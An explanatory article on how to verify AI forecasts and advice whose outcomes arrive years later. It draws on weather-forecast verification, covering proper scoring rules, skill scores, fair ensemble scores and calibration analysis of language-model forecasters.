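# Evaluating AI predictions and advice with long-delayed outcomes: lessons from weather forecast verification

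## Why delayed outcomes make predictions hard to judge

Forecast verification, the systematic comparison of forecasts with what later happened, comes from meteorology. According to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, it drew little attention before 1880. In 1884, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experimental programme of tornado forecasts, and meteorologists have been working out how to grade forecasts ever since. They now grade machine-learned weather models in much the same way. Other AI systems also make predictions or give advice, some of which can't be checked for years. How much of the meteorologists' practice applies to those systems depends largely on how late the outcomes come and how many there are.

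A weather service that forecasts rain or no rain for one city every day has about 365 outcomes by the end of the year. *Forecast verification*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization's working group on the subject (JWGFVR), gives a made-up example of one such year. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 105 days, 82 of which had a rain forecast. One year of data is enough to suggest that this forecaster predicts rain a little too often.

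A forecaster who looks ten years ahead gets one outcome a decade. Forecasting more often hardly helps, because ten-year forecasts made today and tomorrow cover the same period except for a day at each end, so an event that makes one wrong will very probably make the other wrong too. Collecting 365 ten-year outcomes that do not overlap would take 3,650 years. Asking many different ten-year questions at once yields more outcomes, but they still take ten years to arrive, and a single war or recession can change a large share of them.

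By the time a ten-year forecast can be checked, its makers have probably long since retired the system that produced it, so anyone who wants to know whether to trust the current system has to reason by analogy from an earlier one. *Distinguishing Uncertainty, Diversity and Insight*, a set of slides by the statistician Leonard Smith (2014), separates "weather-like" from "climate-like" problems. In weather-like problems, forecasters have a large archive of past forecasts and their outcomes, and a model stays in use for far longer than it takes to check any one forecast. Monday's weather forecast, for example, can be checked on Tuesday, while the same model is still running. In climate-like problems, the archive is small at best and the model's working life is much shorter than the delay. Smith writes that "one cannot wait 50 years for out-of-sample observations", where "out-of-sample" means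 data that played no part in building the model.

### Basic terms

A forecast can be a single value (a high of 21 degrees), a yes-or-no answer, or a probability. The outcome is what happens, and a question settles when its outcome becomes known. The delay, or lead time, is the time between issuing a forecast and learning its outcome.

Measurements of outcomes contain errors. Rain gauges miss some rain, and a single gauge may poorly represent rainfall across a district. Meteorologists mostly ignore these errors, as JWGFVR acknowledges, adding that this does little harm when the errors in the observations are much smaller than those in the forecasts. Where instruments are sparse, meteorologists often use a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model that uses physical equations to compute how the atmosphere evolves. The most widely used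 reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

The base rate, which meteorologists call climatology, is the long-run frequency of an event. In the made-up year above, rain fell on 29% of days. The forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%, which is less impressive than it sounds because someone who never forecast rain would have been right on 260 days, or 71%. Verification therefore always needs a reference forecast, a simple method that the forecaster ought to beat. The usual reference is the base rate. Another is persistence, which repeats the latest observation, so tomorrow's forecast is today's weather.

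An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread expresses uncertainty. Small errors in the starting state of the atmosphere can grow into large ones, so weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting states and look at how far the runs diverge. Thompson and Smith (2019) object in *Escape from model-land* that treating 30 rainy runs out of 100 as a 30% chance of rain assumes the model's equations are right. If the equations are slightly wrong, the ensemble can be badly misleading however well it covers the starting states. This problem is manageable for daily weather, because forecasters soon see from outcomes when an ensemble is too narrow or off centre. Outcomes for the climate of 2100 are not yet available, so experts have to make the correction by judgement. Thompson and Smith give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC),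 the UN's scientific panel on climate, which assessed the range that climate models gave for global average temperature in 2100. The models' spread implied a 90% chance that the true value would fall inside that range, but the IPCC put the chance at only about two in three.

An emulator is a machine-learned model trained to reproduce the behaviour of a physical system or a physics-based model. Some emulators learn the atmosphere's behaviour from a reanalysis such as ERA5. Others learn to imitate a physics-based climate model, and they can reproduce that model very closely but still be wrong about the climate.

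### Murphy's three senses of a good forecast

People who call a forecast good may mean different things. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three meanings, and meteorologists still use his terms. Consistency is how closely the forecast matches what the forecaster believes. Quality is how closely forecasts match outcomes. Value is the benefit, in money or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecast.

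Forecasters fully control whether their forecasts are consistent with their own judgement, but outsiders can rarely check. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) points out that this judgement exists only in the forecaster's mind. If a presenter privately thinks rain has a 30% chance but announces 50%, for fear of complaints from people caught without umbrellas, the forecast is inconsistent, and nobody else can tell from that one forecast. With a language model, it is not even clear what would count as the private judgement. The usual remedy is to encourage consistency indirectly, by grading forecasts with a formula under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

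Most verification measures forecast quality. JWGFVR lists nine aspects of quality, including bias, accuracy and skill (accuracy relative to a reference forecast), and a forecast can score well on one and badly on another. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) gives the example of someone who forecasts the annual average high temperature every day. Over a year the errors cancel, so the forecasts have no bias, but they are far too cold in summer and far too warm in winter. A forecaster who is ten degrees Fahrenheit too warm every day has a large bias but may still be closer to the truth on most days.

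The value of a forecast depends on who uses it. JWGFVR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is of high quality but almost no use to anyone. Conversely, a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts every one in the wrong spot scores badly on most standard measures, yet a forecaster writing a public warning for the region may find it very helpful. Improving a temperature forecast by a few degrees matters little to most people, but it can matter a lot to a traveller when the temperature is near freezing, or to a power company planning its load. Measuring value properly requires studying the users. Brooks and Doswell said they had nothing quantitative to offer on value because they had not done such a study.

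No single number can capture all this, partly because the comparisons need different data. Consistency requires the forecaster's beliefs, quality requires outcomes, and value requires users' decisions and their costs. The three can also conflict. When missing a fog is very costly, an airport may be best served by a forecaster who predicts fog more often than she expects it. Her forecasts are then more valuable but less consistent with her beliefs, and she will do much worse on a score that squares the errors. Murphy found, more generally, that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear. Unless the different aspects of quality are measured separately, a forecast with a better score is not necessarily more useful.

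Even for quality alone, a single score hides differences between forecasters. Brooks and Doswell compare one forecaster who is wrong by one degree on each of ten days with another who is exactly right on nine days and wrong by ten degrees on the tenth. Both have an average error of one degree, but most users would probably prefer the first. In 1948 the statistician Glenn Brier warned, in a remark that Brooks and Doswell quote, against "the search for and insistence upon a single index". The habit has persisted. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI and physics-based weather models, observes that people still often overlook value because many assume that quality brings it automatically.

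Delay affects the quality, value and consistency of a forecast unequally. Quality cannot be assessed until the outcome is known, and neither can most of the value, although the user has to act on the forecast long before then. A forecaster could know on the day of issue whether the forecast is consistent with their own judgment, but consistency is the only one of the three that outsiders cannot observe directly.

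### What makes weather a favourable case

Murphy and a co-author compared forecasting in different fields and suggested that other forecasting systems might benefit from acquiring some of meteorology's characteristics. Some of those characteristics are features of the weather itself, though, so other fields can't simply adopt them, and four of these matter most here.

Several features of weather forecasting make its predictions easier to judge. Forecasters answer the same or nearly the same question repeatedly, and each answer adds an outcome to a growing archive, as Smith (2017) stresses in *Science, Simulation and Insight*. Once a service has fixed which gauge to read and how much water counts as rain, its forecasters and critics use the same measurement. Base rates are also known, because decades of records show how often it rains in a given place in March, and next March will probably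 not be very different. Finally, the forecast does not affect whether it rains, even if people respond by taking umbrellas or cancelling picnics.

Machine-learned weather models that forecast a few days ahead enjoy all four. The AI systems with long delays each lack some of them.

### Three kinds of AI system with late outcomes

The first kind is a language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, used to answer questions about world events. To turn one into a forecaster, companies usually add a program that takes it through a long research process with prompts and search tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example from July 2026. The blog's author asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections such as colds would fall by half in the United States by 2040. The system answered 7%, with 212 sources,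 after five minutes and at a cost of eight dollars. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, a person with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the question was read.

The three agree, but they could all be wrong, and the outcome is fourteen years off. It may not be clear even then. According to the FutureSearch system's explanation, the United States does not routinely count colds across the population, and the pandemic distorted the years that would serve as the baseline. This question therefore lacks agreed measurement as well as repetition. It also has no obvious base rate, since nobody has a list of comparable attempts to halve the common cold. The forecast itself may affect the outcome. A donor who reads "7%" and withdraws money from the project makes success less likely. Harford (2026), in *AI can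 forecast the future. Should we let it?*, remarks that predictions are often an attempt to shape the future as well as to describe it.

Some questions for language models are easier to judge than this. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, set up a standing test of 1,000 regularly updated questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows when forecasts are submitted. Some of the questions come from data series such as share prices and interest rates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that these ask whether a value will be higher or lower on a future date than on the day of the forecast. Slides from ForecastBench (2025) give eight delays for each such question, from 7 days to 3,650. The seven-day questions are similar to weather forecasts. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by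 superforecasters, describes the data-series questions as having plentiful historical data, clear base rates and quick feedback. At 3,650 days, the historical data is still available but the feedback is no longer quick, because a forecast made in 2024 can't be checked until 2034.

ForecastBench also includes questions on topics such as elections and wars, which rarely recur in the same form. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the standard ways of breaking a score into its parts suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not carry over easily to a mixture of topics and delays. The questions also vary in difficulty. Harford contrasts whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030.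 A forecaster who gets mostly easy questions like the Scottish one will look very skilled.

Climate emulators, which make projections for decades ahead, pose a different problem. Measurement is mostly not an obstacle, since temperature will still be measurable in 2060. Projections don't affect the climate directly, but one that persuades governments to cut emissions will alter the future it describes. Climate emulators chiefly lack repetition and a reliable base rate. Thompson notes in *Evaluating climate-like models* that people want predictions further ahead than the detailed observational record goes back, and that old data may not even be relevant once the system has moved into a new state. This is a particular worry for machine-learned models. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the training data should cover roughly the full range of inputs and outputs, so that the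 model never has to extrapolate. A world warmer than any on record falls outside the range of past observations. Developers can fill the gap with output from physics-based climate models, but then the emulator inherits those models' errors.

Advisers, meaning AI systems that recommend actions, are the hardest of the three to grade. A business might ask one whether to start a product line, or a ministry might ask whether to change a rule. The adviser must predict what will happen if the client acts and what will happen if the client doesn't, but only one of the two ever happens. *CivWorldBench* (2026) notes that benchmarks scored against real events have no alternative trajectories to compare.

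A conditional forecast can come true without showing whether the condition caused the outcome. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. Perhaps they win because the economy is already bad and voters blame the Republican president, and the bad economy then continues. The forecast "if they win, the economy will probably be bad" would come true, but a voter would have learned nothing about whether electing them did any harm. Observing the outcome can settle a conditional question if the condition is met, but it cannot settle the causal question, which is the one an adviser's client cares about.

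Advice also lacks the other features that make weather forecasts easier to verify. Few clients face the same decision twice in the same circumstances. What counts as a good result depends on the client and may change before the result is known. Hardly anyone records how often things go well without the advice, so there is rarely a base rate for comparison. And while a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, advice is useful only if someone acts on it and the action changes what happens.

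## Scoring rules for probability forecasts

Meteorologists use scoring rules, formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a number, to encourage consistency in Murphy's sense. A badly chosen formula lets forecasters improve their scores by reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He proposed a formula that he thought could not "influence the forecaster in any undesirable way".

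### The Brier score

Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average over all forecasts of

(p − x)²

and lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier originally added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so his numbers are twice as large as modern ones. On the modern scale, ten actual rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who had forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The US National Weather Service later used a slightly modified version for its rain probabilities, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988).

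The Brier score is proper, which means that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes. The proof is short. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is q and reports p. With probability q it rains and she scores (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it stays dry and she scores p². Her expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

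She can't change the last term, because it depends only on her belief. Reporting p instead of q adds (p − q)² to her expected score, which is zero only if p = q. A presenter who believes the chance is 30% but announces 50% expects to score 0.25 instead of 0.21.

The squaring is essential because the absolute error |p − x| can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, so if q = 0.3, the honest report has an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 0 has an expected error of only 0.30. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that under this score the best report is always 0 or 1, unless the forecaster believes the probability is exactly 50%, in which case all reports do equally well.

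Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected accuracy by reporting 30%, but she would do equally well by reporting 1% or 49%. Accuracy is therefore not strictly proper, since under a strictly proper score the honest report is the only best report. Several studies of language-model forecasters report accuracy, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise using it only as a sanity check.

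There are infinitely many strictly proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a general recipe for them, which is easiest to see in a graph. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score, q(1 − q), forms an arch when plotted against her belief q. If her report is fixed at p while her belief varies, her expected score is a straight line that touches the arch at q = p and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between the line and the arch is her expected penalty for reporting p when she believes q. Any other smooth arch with no straight stretches yields a strictly proper score in the same way.

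### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. This score is strictly proper too. Reporting p instead of q worsens the expected score by q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for very small and very large probabilities. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster gives it 0.1%. This error raises her expected Brier score by about 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the increase from giving 60% to heads on a fair coin toss. Under the logarithmic score, the same tenfold error raises her expected score by 0.014, compared with 0.020 for the coin. If she gives an event no chance at all and it happens, her logarithmic score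 is infinite and no later forecasts can make her average finite again, whereas a single Brier score is never worse than 1.

This makes the logarithmic score attractive for questions about rare disasters, but also sensitive to wrongly recorded outcomes. Paleka and colleagues consider a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fixed share of outcomes is recorded the wrong way round. If that share is 5%, an otherwise perfect forecaster improves her expected score by never forecasting below about 9% or above about 91%. The score is still proper in a sense, but for the recorded outcome rather than the real one. Someone who believes the probability is 1% and knows the error rate should report 5.9% under both the logarithmic and Brier scores. Wrong or disputed records are probably a bigger problem when outcomes are long delayed, because definitions and data series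 have more time to change.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and give a probability for every possible value. Let F(y) be the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most y, and let x now be the value that occurs. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is the Brier score for the question "will it be at most y degrees?", added up over every possible y. An equivalent formula is easier to compute for ensembles:

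CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast distribution and E means the average. The first term is the average distance between forecast and outcome. The second gives credit for spread, and without it forecasters would do best to hide their uncertainty and name a single value.

If a forecast gives equal chances to 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 21, the forecast values are on average 2 degrees from the observed temperature. Two random draws from the forecast also differ by 2 degrees on average. The CRPS subtracts half of this second average from the first, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 degree. A forecast of a single value has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. Meteorologists can therefore compare an ensemble with a single forecast on the same scale.

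Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest, from an ensemble of five model runs. The ensemble was overconfident, since the typical error was 1.55 times its typical spread. They multiplied the spread by different factors to find which gave the best average score. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the logarithmic score. They also tried an improper score that other meteorologists had used, the probability that the forecast gave to pressures within one millibar of the observed value. The best factor under that score was 0.02, which amounts to claiming near certainty.

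### Skill scores and the choice of reference

A Brier score of 0.1 is poor for an event that happens once in a hundred days and impressive for a coin toss. Meteorologists therefore convert scores into skill scores, which give the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, so the Brier skill score is

1 − (system's score ÷ reference's score).

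The skill score is 1 for a perfect system, 0 for one that scores the same as the reference forecast, and negative for one that does worse. Brier's ten forecasts have a skill score of 1 − 0.095/0.21 = 0.55 against a constant forecast of 30%.

Whether a system appears skillful can depend on the reference forecast it is compared with. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a system has a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. The system does better than a reference that always forecasts a 50% chance of rain, which scores 0.25, but worse than one that always forecasts 30%, which scores 0.21.

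| Reference forecast | Reference's expected Brier score | System's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Certain rain on a random 30% of days, certainly dry otherwise | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The system's developers could truthfully advertise a skill of 43%, though a user would do better with the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over individual forecasts can give all constant forecasts the same expected value, so skill has no neutral zero point. They suggest requiring a system to beat the best unskilled forecast, or else avoiding the word "skill" and publishing the scores side by side.

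Pooling unlike cases can also inflate measured skill, as JWGFVR warns. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in a dry town and 90% of days in a wet one. Someone who always forecasts the local base rate scores 0.09. Across both towns the base rate is 50%, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Measured against that constant forecast, the forecaster has a skill of 64%, although she knows only how often it rains in each town.

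Question sets for language models mix base rates even more freely. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions has an average Brier score of 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but cuts her score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. Separate skill scores for the two groups would show where each forecaster did well.

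A skill score can also be improper, even when the underlying score is proper, if the evaluator computes the base rate from the outcomes being scored. Those outcomes then affect both the reference and the forecaster's own score. Gneiting and Raftery cite Murphy's finding that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but an evaluator with only ten outcomes can't rely on this. The evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the reference in advance from other data. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the Brier skill score then stays proper.

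### Fair scores for ensembles of different sizes

When forecasters get a probability by counting an ensemble's rainy runs, a small ensemble gives a noisy count, and the noise makes the score worse. If each of m independent runs has rain with probability p, and the true chance of rain is q, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + p(1 − p)/m.

For a model with p = q = 0.25, the last term is 0.019 with ten runs and 0.004 with fifty. The same model therefore scores better when it is run more times. This affects comparisons between machine-learned and physics-based models, because machine-learned models need much less computation per run and so can be run more times.

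The last term also shrinks as p moves towards 0 or 1, so developers can improve their expected score by making their runs overconfident. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calculates the size of this effect when the true chance of rain is 25%. An ensemble of two runs gets its best expected Brier score if neither run ever predicts rain. With four runs, the expected score is best when each run has a 17% chance of predicting rain, and with eight runs the best chance is 21%.

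Ferro's remedy is a fair score, whose expected value is best when the runs come from the same distribution as the weather. For the Brier score, he subtracts i(m − i)/(m²(m − 1)), where i is the number of runs with rain. On average, this exactly cancels the last term above. The fair CRPS makes a similar correction by averaging the differences only over pairs of distinct runs. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that, without such corrections, the CRPS favours too little spread and the logarithmic score too much.

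Developers of machine-learned weather models disagree about whether to use the fair version. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses the fair CRPS so that ensemble size doesn't affect the average score. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) uses the ordinary CRPS for two reasons. The fair score requires independent runs, which its ensemble lacks because it combines models trained from different random seeds, and users will receive a finite ensemble anyway. With about 50 runs, the difference between the two scores is small.

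Scoring an ensemble as issued and using the fair score, which corrects for the number of runs, are both defensible because they answer different questions. The documentation for the scoring package scoringrules, *Ensemble forecasts*, notes that decision makers have only the runs they are given, which is a reason to score the ensemble as issued. The fair score is better suited to finding out which underlying model is better, and *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of how to compare differently configured models. A probability that a language model states directly, such as "30%", needs no correction because it wasn't calculated by counting runs.

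### Gambling for rank

A proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters want a good expected score. In a contest with one prize, they want to come first instead. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

An easy way to do this is to base the forecasts for all linked questions on one guess. Suppose a contest has 100 questions about which policies will pass next year, after an election that either party is equally likely to win. Each policy has an 80% chance of passing if party A wins and a 20% chance if party B wins. The honest forecast is 50% for every question, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler who assumes that A will win forecasts 80% for every question. She scores about 0.16 if A wins and about 0.52 if B wins. Her expected score is 0.34, much worse than 0.25, but she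 has roughly an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. If a second gambler bets on B, the honest forecaster will almost certainly come second, behind the gambler who guessed right.

This can happen without anyone gambling on purpose. If a developer tests twenty language models with different political leanings and picks the top-ranked one, it may just be the model whose leaning matched the election. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models make such consistent bets, and note that they often answer related questions inconsistently. Still, the risk is greater with long delays, because the outcomes of ten-year questions are likely to share a few large causes.

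The most direct remedy is to reward the score itself, for example by paying each forecaster an amount that falls linearly as her Brier score rises. The gambler above would then lose money on average. If there can be only one prize, the organiser can hold a lottery among the n forecasters. Each forecaster's chance of winning is 1/n, plus 1/n times the amount by which her Brier score is below the average of the others' scores. These chances add up to 1, and forecasters maximise their own by reporting honestly.

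Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and reporting how much their scores vary as well as the average. The forecast date must also change between periods, so that a single event, such as an election, doesn't affect the outcomes in all of them. This is practical for questions that settle within months, but not for those that take ten years.

### Grading a model with the score it was trained on

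Developers also use proper scores to train models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts named its AIFS-CRPS model after the score used to train it. Evaluators who then grade the model with the CRPS might be giving it an unfair advantage.

There is a good case for training and evaluating a model with the same score. Gneiting and Raftery recommend choosing a training score that suits the problem, and if the CRPS measures what users need, a model that scores well on it should serve them well. A perfect forecast would also have the best expected value under every proper score. But proper scores can disagree about the imperfect forecasts that real models make, as they did about how much to widen the pressure ensemble. A model tuned to the CRPS may therefore beat an equally useful model tuned to the logarithmic score just because the evaluator chose the CRPS.

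A bigger concern is that a model can have flaws its training score doesn't measure. Developers usually compute the CRPS separately at each point on the map and then average the results. Shuffling the ensemble's runs independently at every point would leave this average unchanged, but the individual runs would no longer show realistic weather patterns.

In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared versions of AIFS-CRPS trained with different scores. One used a nearly fair CRPS, another used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to a whole map at once, and a third applied the energy score mainly to small neighbourhoods. The three had broadly similar skill on standard measures, though in the tropics the neighbourhood version did somewhat better and the whole-map version somewhat worse.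 In further experiments, training that explicitly accounted for spatial scale made the forecast maps more realistic, a quality that the standard measures mostly miss.

It seems reasonable to report the training score but not rely on it alone. For example, *WeatherNext 3* also reports a CRPS computed on averages and maxima over patches of the map. For language models, Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

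### What delay does to a score

The Brier score is calculated the same way however long the outcome takes. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and that forecast will score 0.005 if they don't and 0.86 if they do. But delay affects the incentive to be honest, because a promised score encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares about it and believes that someone will apply it.

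Suppose a forecaster cares a tenth as much about a score in 2040 as about one tomorrow. Honesty still gives her the best expected score, but the delay shrinks the expected penalty for reporting p when she believes q from (p − q)² to 0.1(p − q)², so other motives have more influence. If her client likes high numbers, and pleasing him is worth 0.04p to her on the same scale, she will overstate a probability by 2 percentage points when the score comes tomorrow and by 20 when it comes in 2040.

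Worse problems arise if the chance of being graded depends on the outcome. A forecaster who believes a disaster has a 10% chance, but expects that it would halve the chance of anyone computing her score, maximizes her expected score by reporting about 5%. The bias can also push forecasts up. For example, the question "will this happen by 2040?" can settle as "yes" at any time but as "no" only in 2040. If the forecaster expects grading to stop in 2030, only a "yes" can be scored, so her best report is 100%.

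As far as anyone knows, the prospect of a future reward doesn't motivate language models. Scores affect them when developers use the scores in training or to decide which model to release, and an outcome in 2040 comes too late for either. Developers can train a model on questions that resolve within weeks and hope that its forecasts for 2040 will also be honest, but the proof that the Brier score is proper doesn't guarantee that they will be.

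## Checking whether stated probabilities match frequencies

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score because her probabilities are systematically too high, too low or too extreme, or because she can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. Only the first fault is often easy to correct. In 1973 Murphy published a way to calculate how much each fault contributes to the score.

### Murphy's three terms

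Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. In group k, let p_k be that probability, f_k the frequency with which the event happened, and w_k the group's share of all forecasts. The average Brier score within the group is

f_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − f_k)p_k² = (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k).

This is the same algebra that proves the Brier score proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Now let f be the base rate across all the groups. Averaging the last term over the groups gives

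Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k) = f(1 − f) − Σ w_k(f_k − f)²,

which statisticians know as a case of the law of total variance. Putting the two lines together gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − f_k)² − Σ w_k(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term, reliability, is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better despite the name. The second, resolution, grows as the groups' frequencies move further from the base rate, and higher is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes and equals the score of someone who always states the base rate.

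Suppose a forecaster says 20% fifty times and 15 of the events happen, and says 80% fifty times and 35 happen. The frequencies are 30% and 70%, and the base rate is 50%. Each group is 10 percentage points from its forecast and 20 from the base rate, so the score is

0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

If she had said 30% and 70% instead, she would have scored 0.21. To do better than that, she would have to distinguish more accurately between events that will happen and events that won't.

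*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applied this split to Claude Opus's forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model had no search tools or market prices. On about 1,500 questions that settled after mid-2025, the terms were 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Perfect calibration would have improved the score by only 0.012. Resolution was the larger weakness. At 0.034, it was only 16% of its maximum possible value, which is the uncertainty term, 0.215.

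Poor calibration can also make a model do worse than someone who always states the base rate, which happens when the reliability term is larger than the resolution. *CHAIN* (2026) presents a forecasting method that cut the average reliability term from 0.045 to 0.014 across three language models and eight datasets. A reliability term of 0.045 would have exceeded the resolution of 0.034 that Claude Opus achieved on the Polymarket questions.

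### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, as long as the base rate stays the same. In the example above, she would say 50% every time, and half the events would happen. Her reliability and resolution terms would both be zero. Her score would be 0.25, which is worse than the overconfident forecaster's 0.22. Her forecasts also wouldn't help anyone who needed to know which events to prepare for.

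The opposite case is a forecaster whose probabilities are inaccurate but still contain useful information. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a language model that estimated its own chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, which implied about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. Yet in about 71% of the possible pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher probability. A mathematician deciding which problems to give the model first could use that ranking and ignore the probabilities.

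### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. If forecasters use many different probabilities, the evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 5–15% and 15–25%. She plots one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of those forecasts for which the event happened on the vertical axis. She usually adds a small histogram of how many forecasts each bin contains.

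A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Points below it mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. In the example, the line from (20%, 30%) to (80%, 70%) is flatter than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of overconfidence. A horizontal line would mean the forecasts had no resolution.

Many diagrams also have a "no skill" line halfway between the diagonal and a horizontal line at the base rate. JWGFVR explains that points between this line and the diagonal improve the Brier skill score. The observed frequency at these points is closer to the forecast probability than to the base rate, so they add more in resolution than they lose in reliability.

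Binning forecasts can be misleading when there are few of them. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. The diagrams looked drastically different with nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and one had a sharp spike near 25%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar spike in a diagram for Claude, between 50% and 60%. That bin held three questions, and all three events happened, which would occur about one time in six even if each had a true chance of 55%.

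In 2007 Bröcker and Smith proposed adding consistency bars to show how far the observed frequencies could differ from the stated probabilities by luck. The evaluator assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, simulates the outcomes many times using the stated probabilities, and marks the range of resulting frequencies. Ten calibrated forecasts of 20% will be followed by zero to four events about 97% of the time. Fifty such forecasts will be followed by 6 to 15 events about 92% of the time, so the 15 events in the example are just inside the bar. The 80% group is equally borderline. But a calibrated forecaster would look at least this overconfident in both groups only about 0.4% of the time, so it is a mistake to check each bar separately and conclude that the forecasts are calibrated.

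These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for long-range questions. In the earlier example, the chances of 100 policies passing all depended on one election. The honest forecast was 50% for each, and if the outcomes were independent, between 42 and 58 policies would usually pass. But about 80 or about 20 would pass, depending on who won, so an excellent forecaster would look badly miscalibrated.

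### Replacing bins with a monotone fit

Dimitriadis and his co-authors offer a method, CORP, that doesn't require choosing bins. The name stands for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible", and the P is for the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm it uses. CORP assumes that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often as events with lower ones, and finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down.

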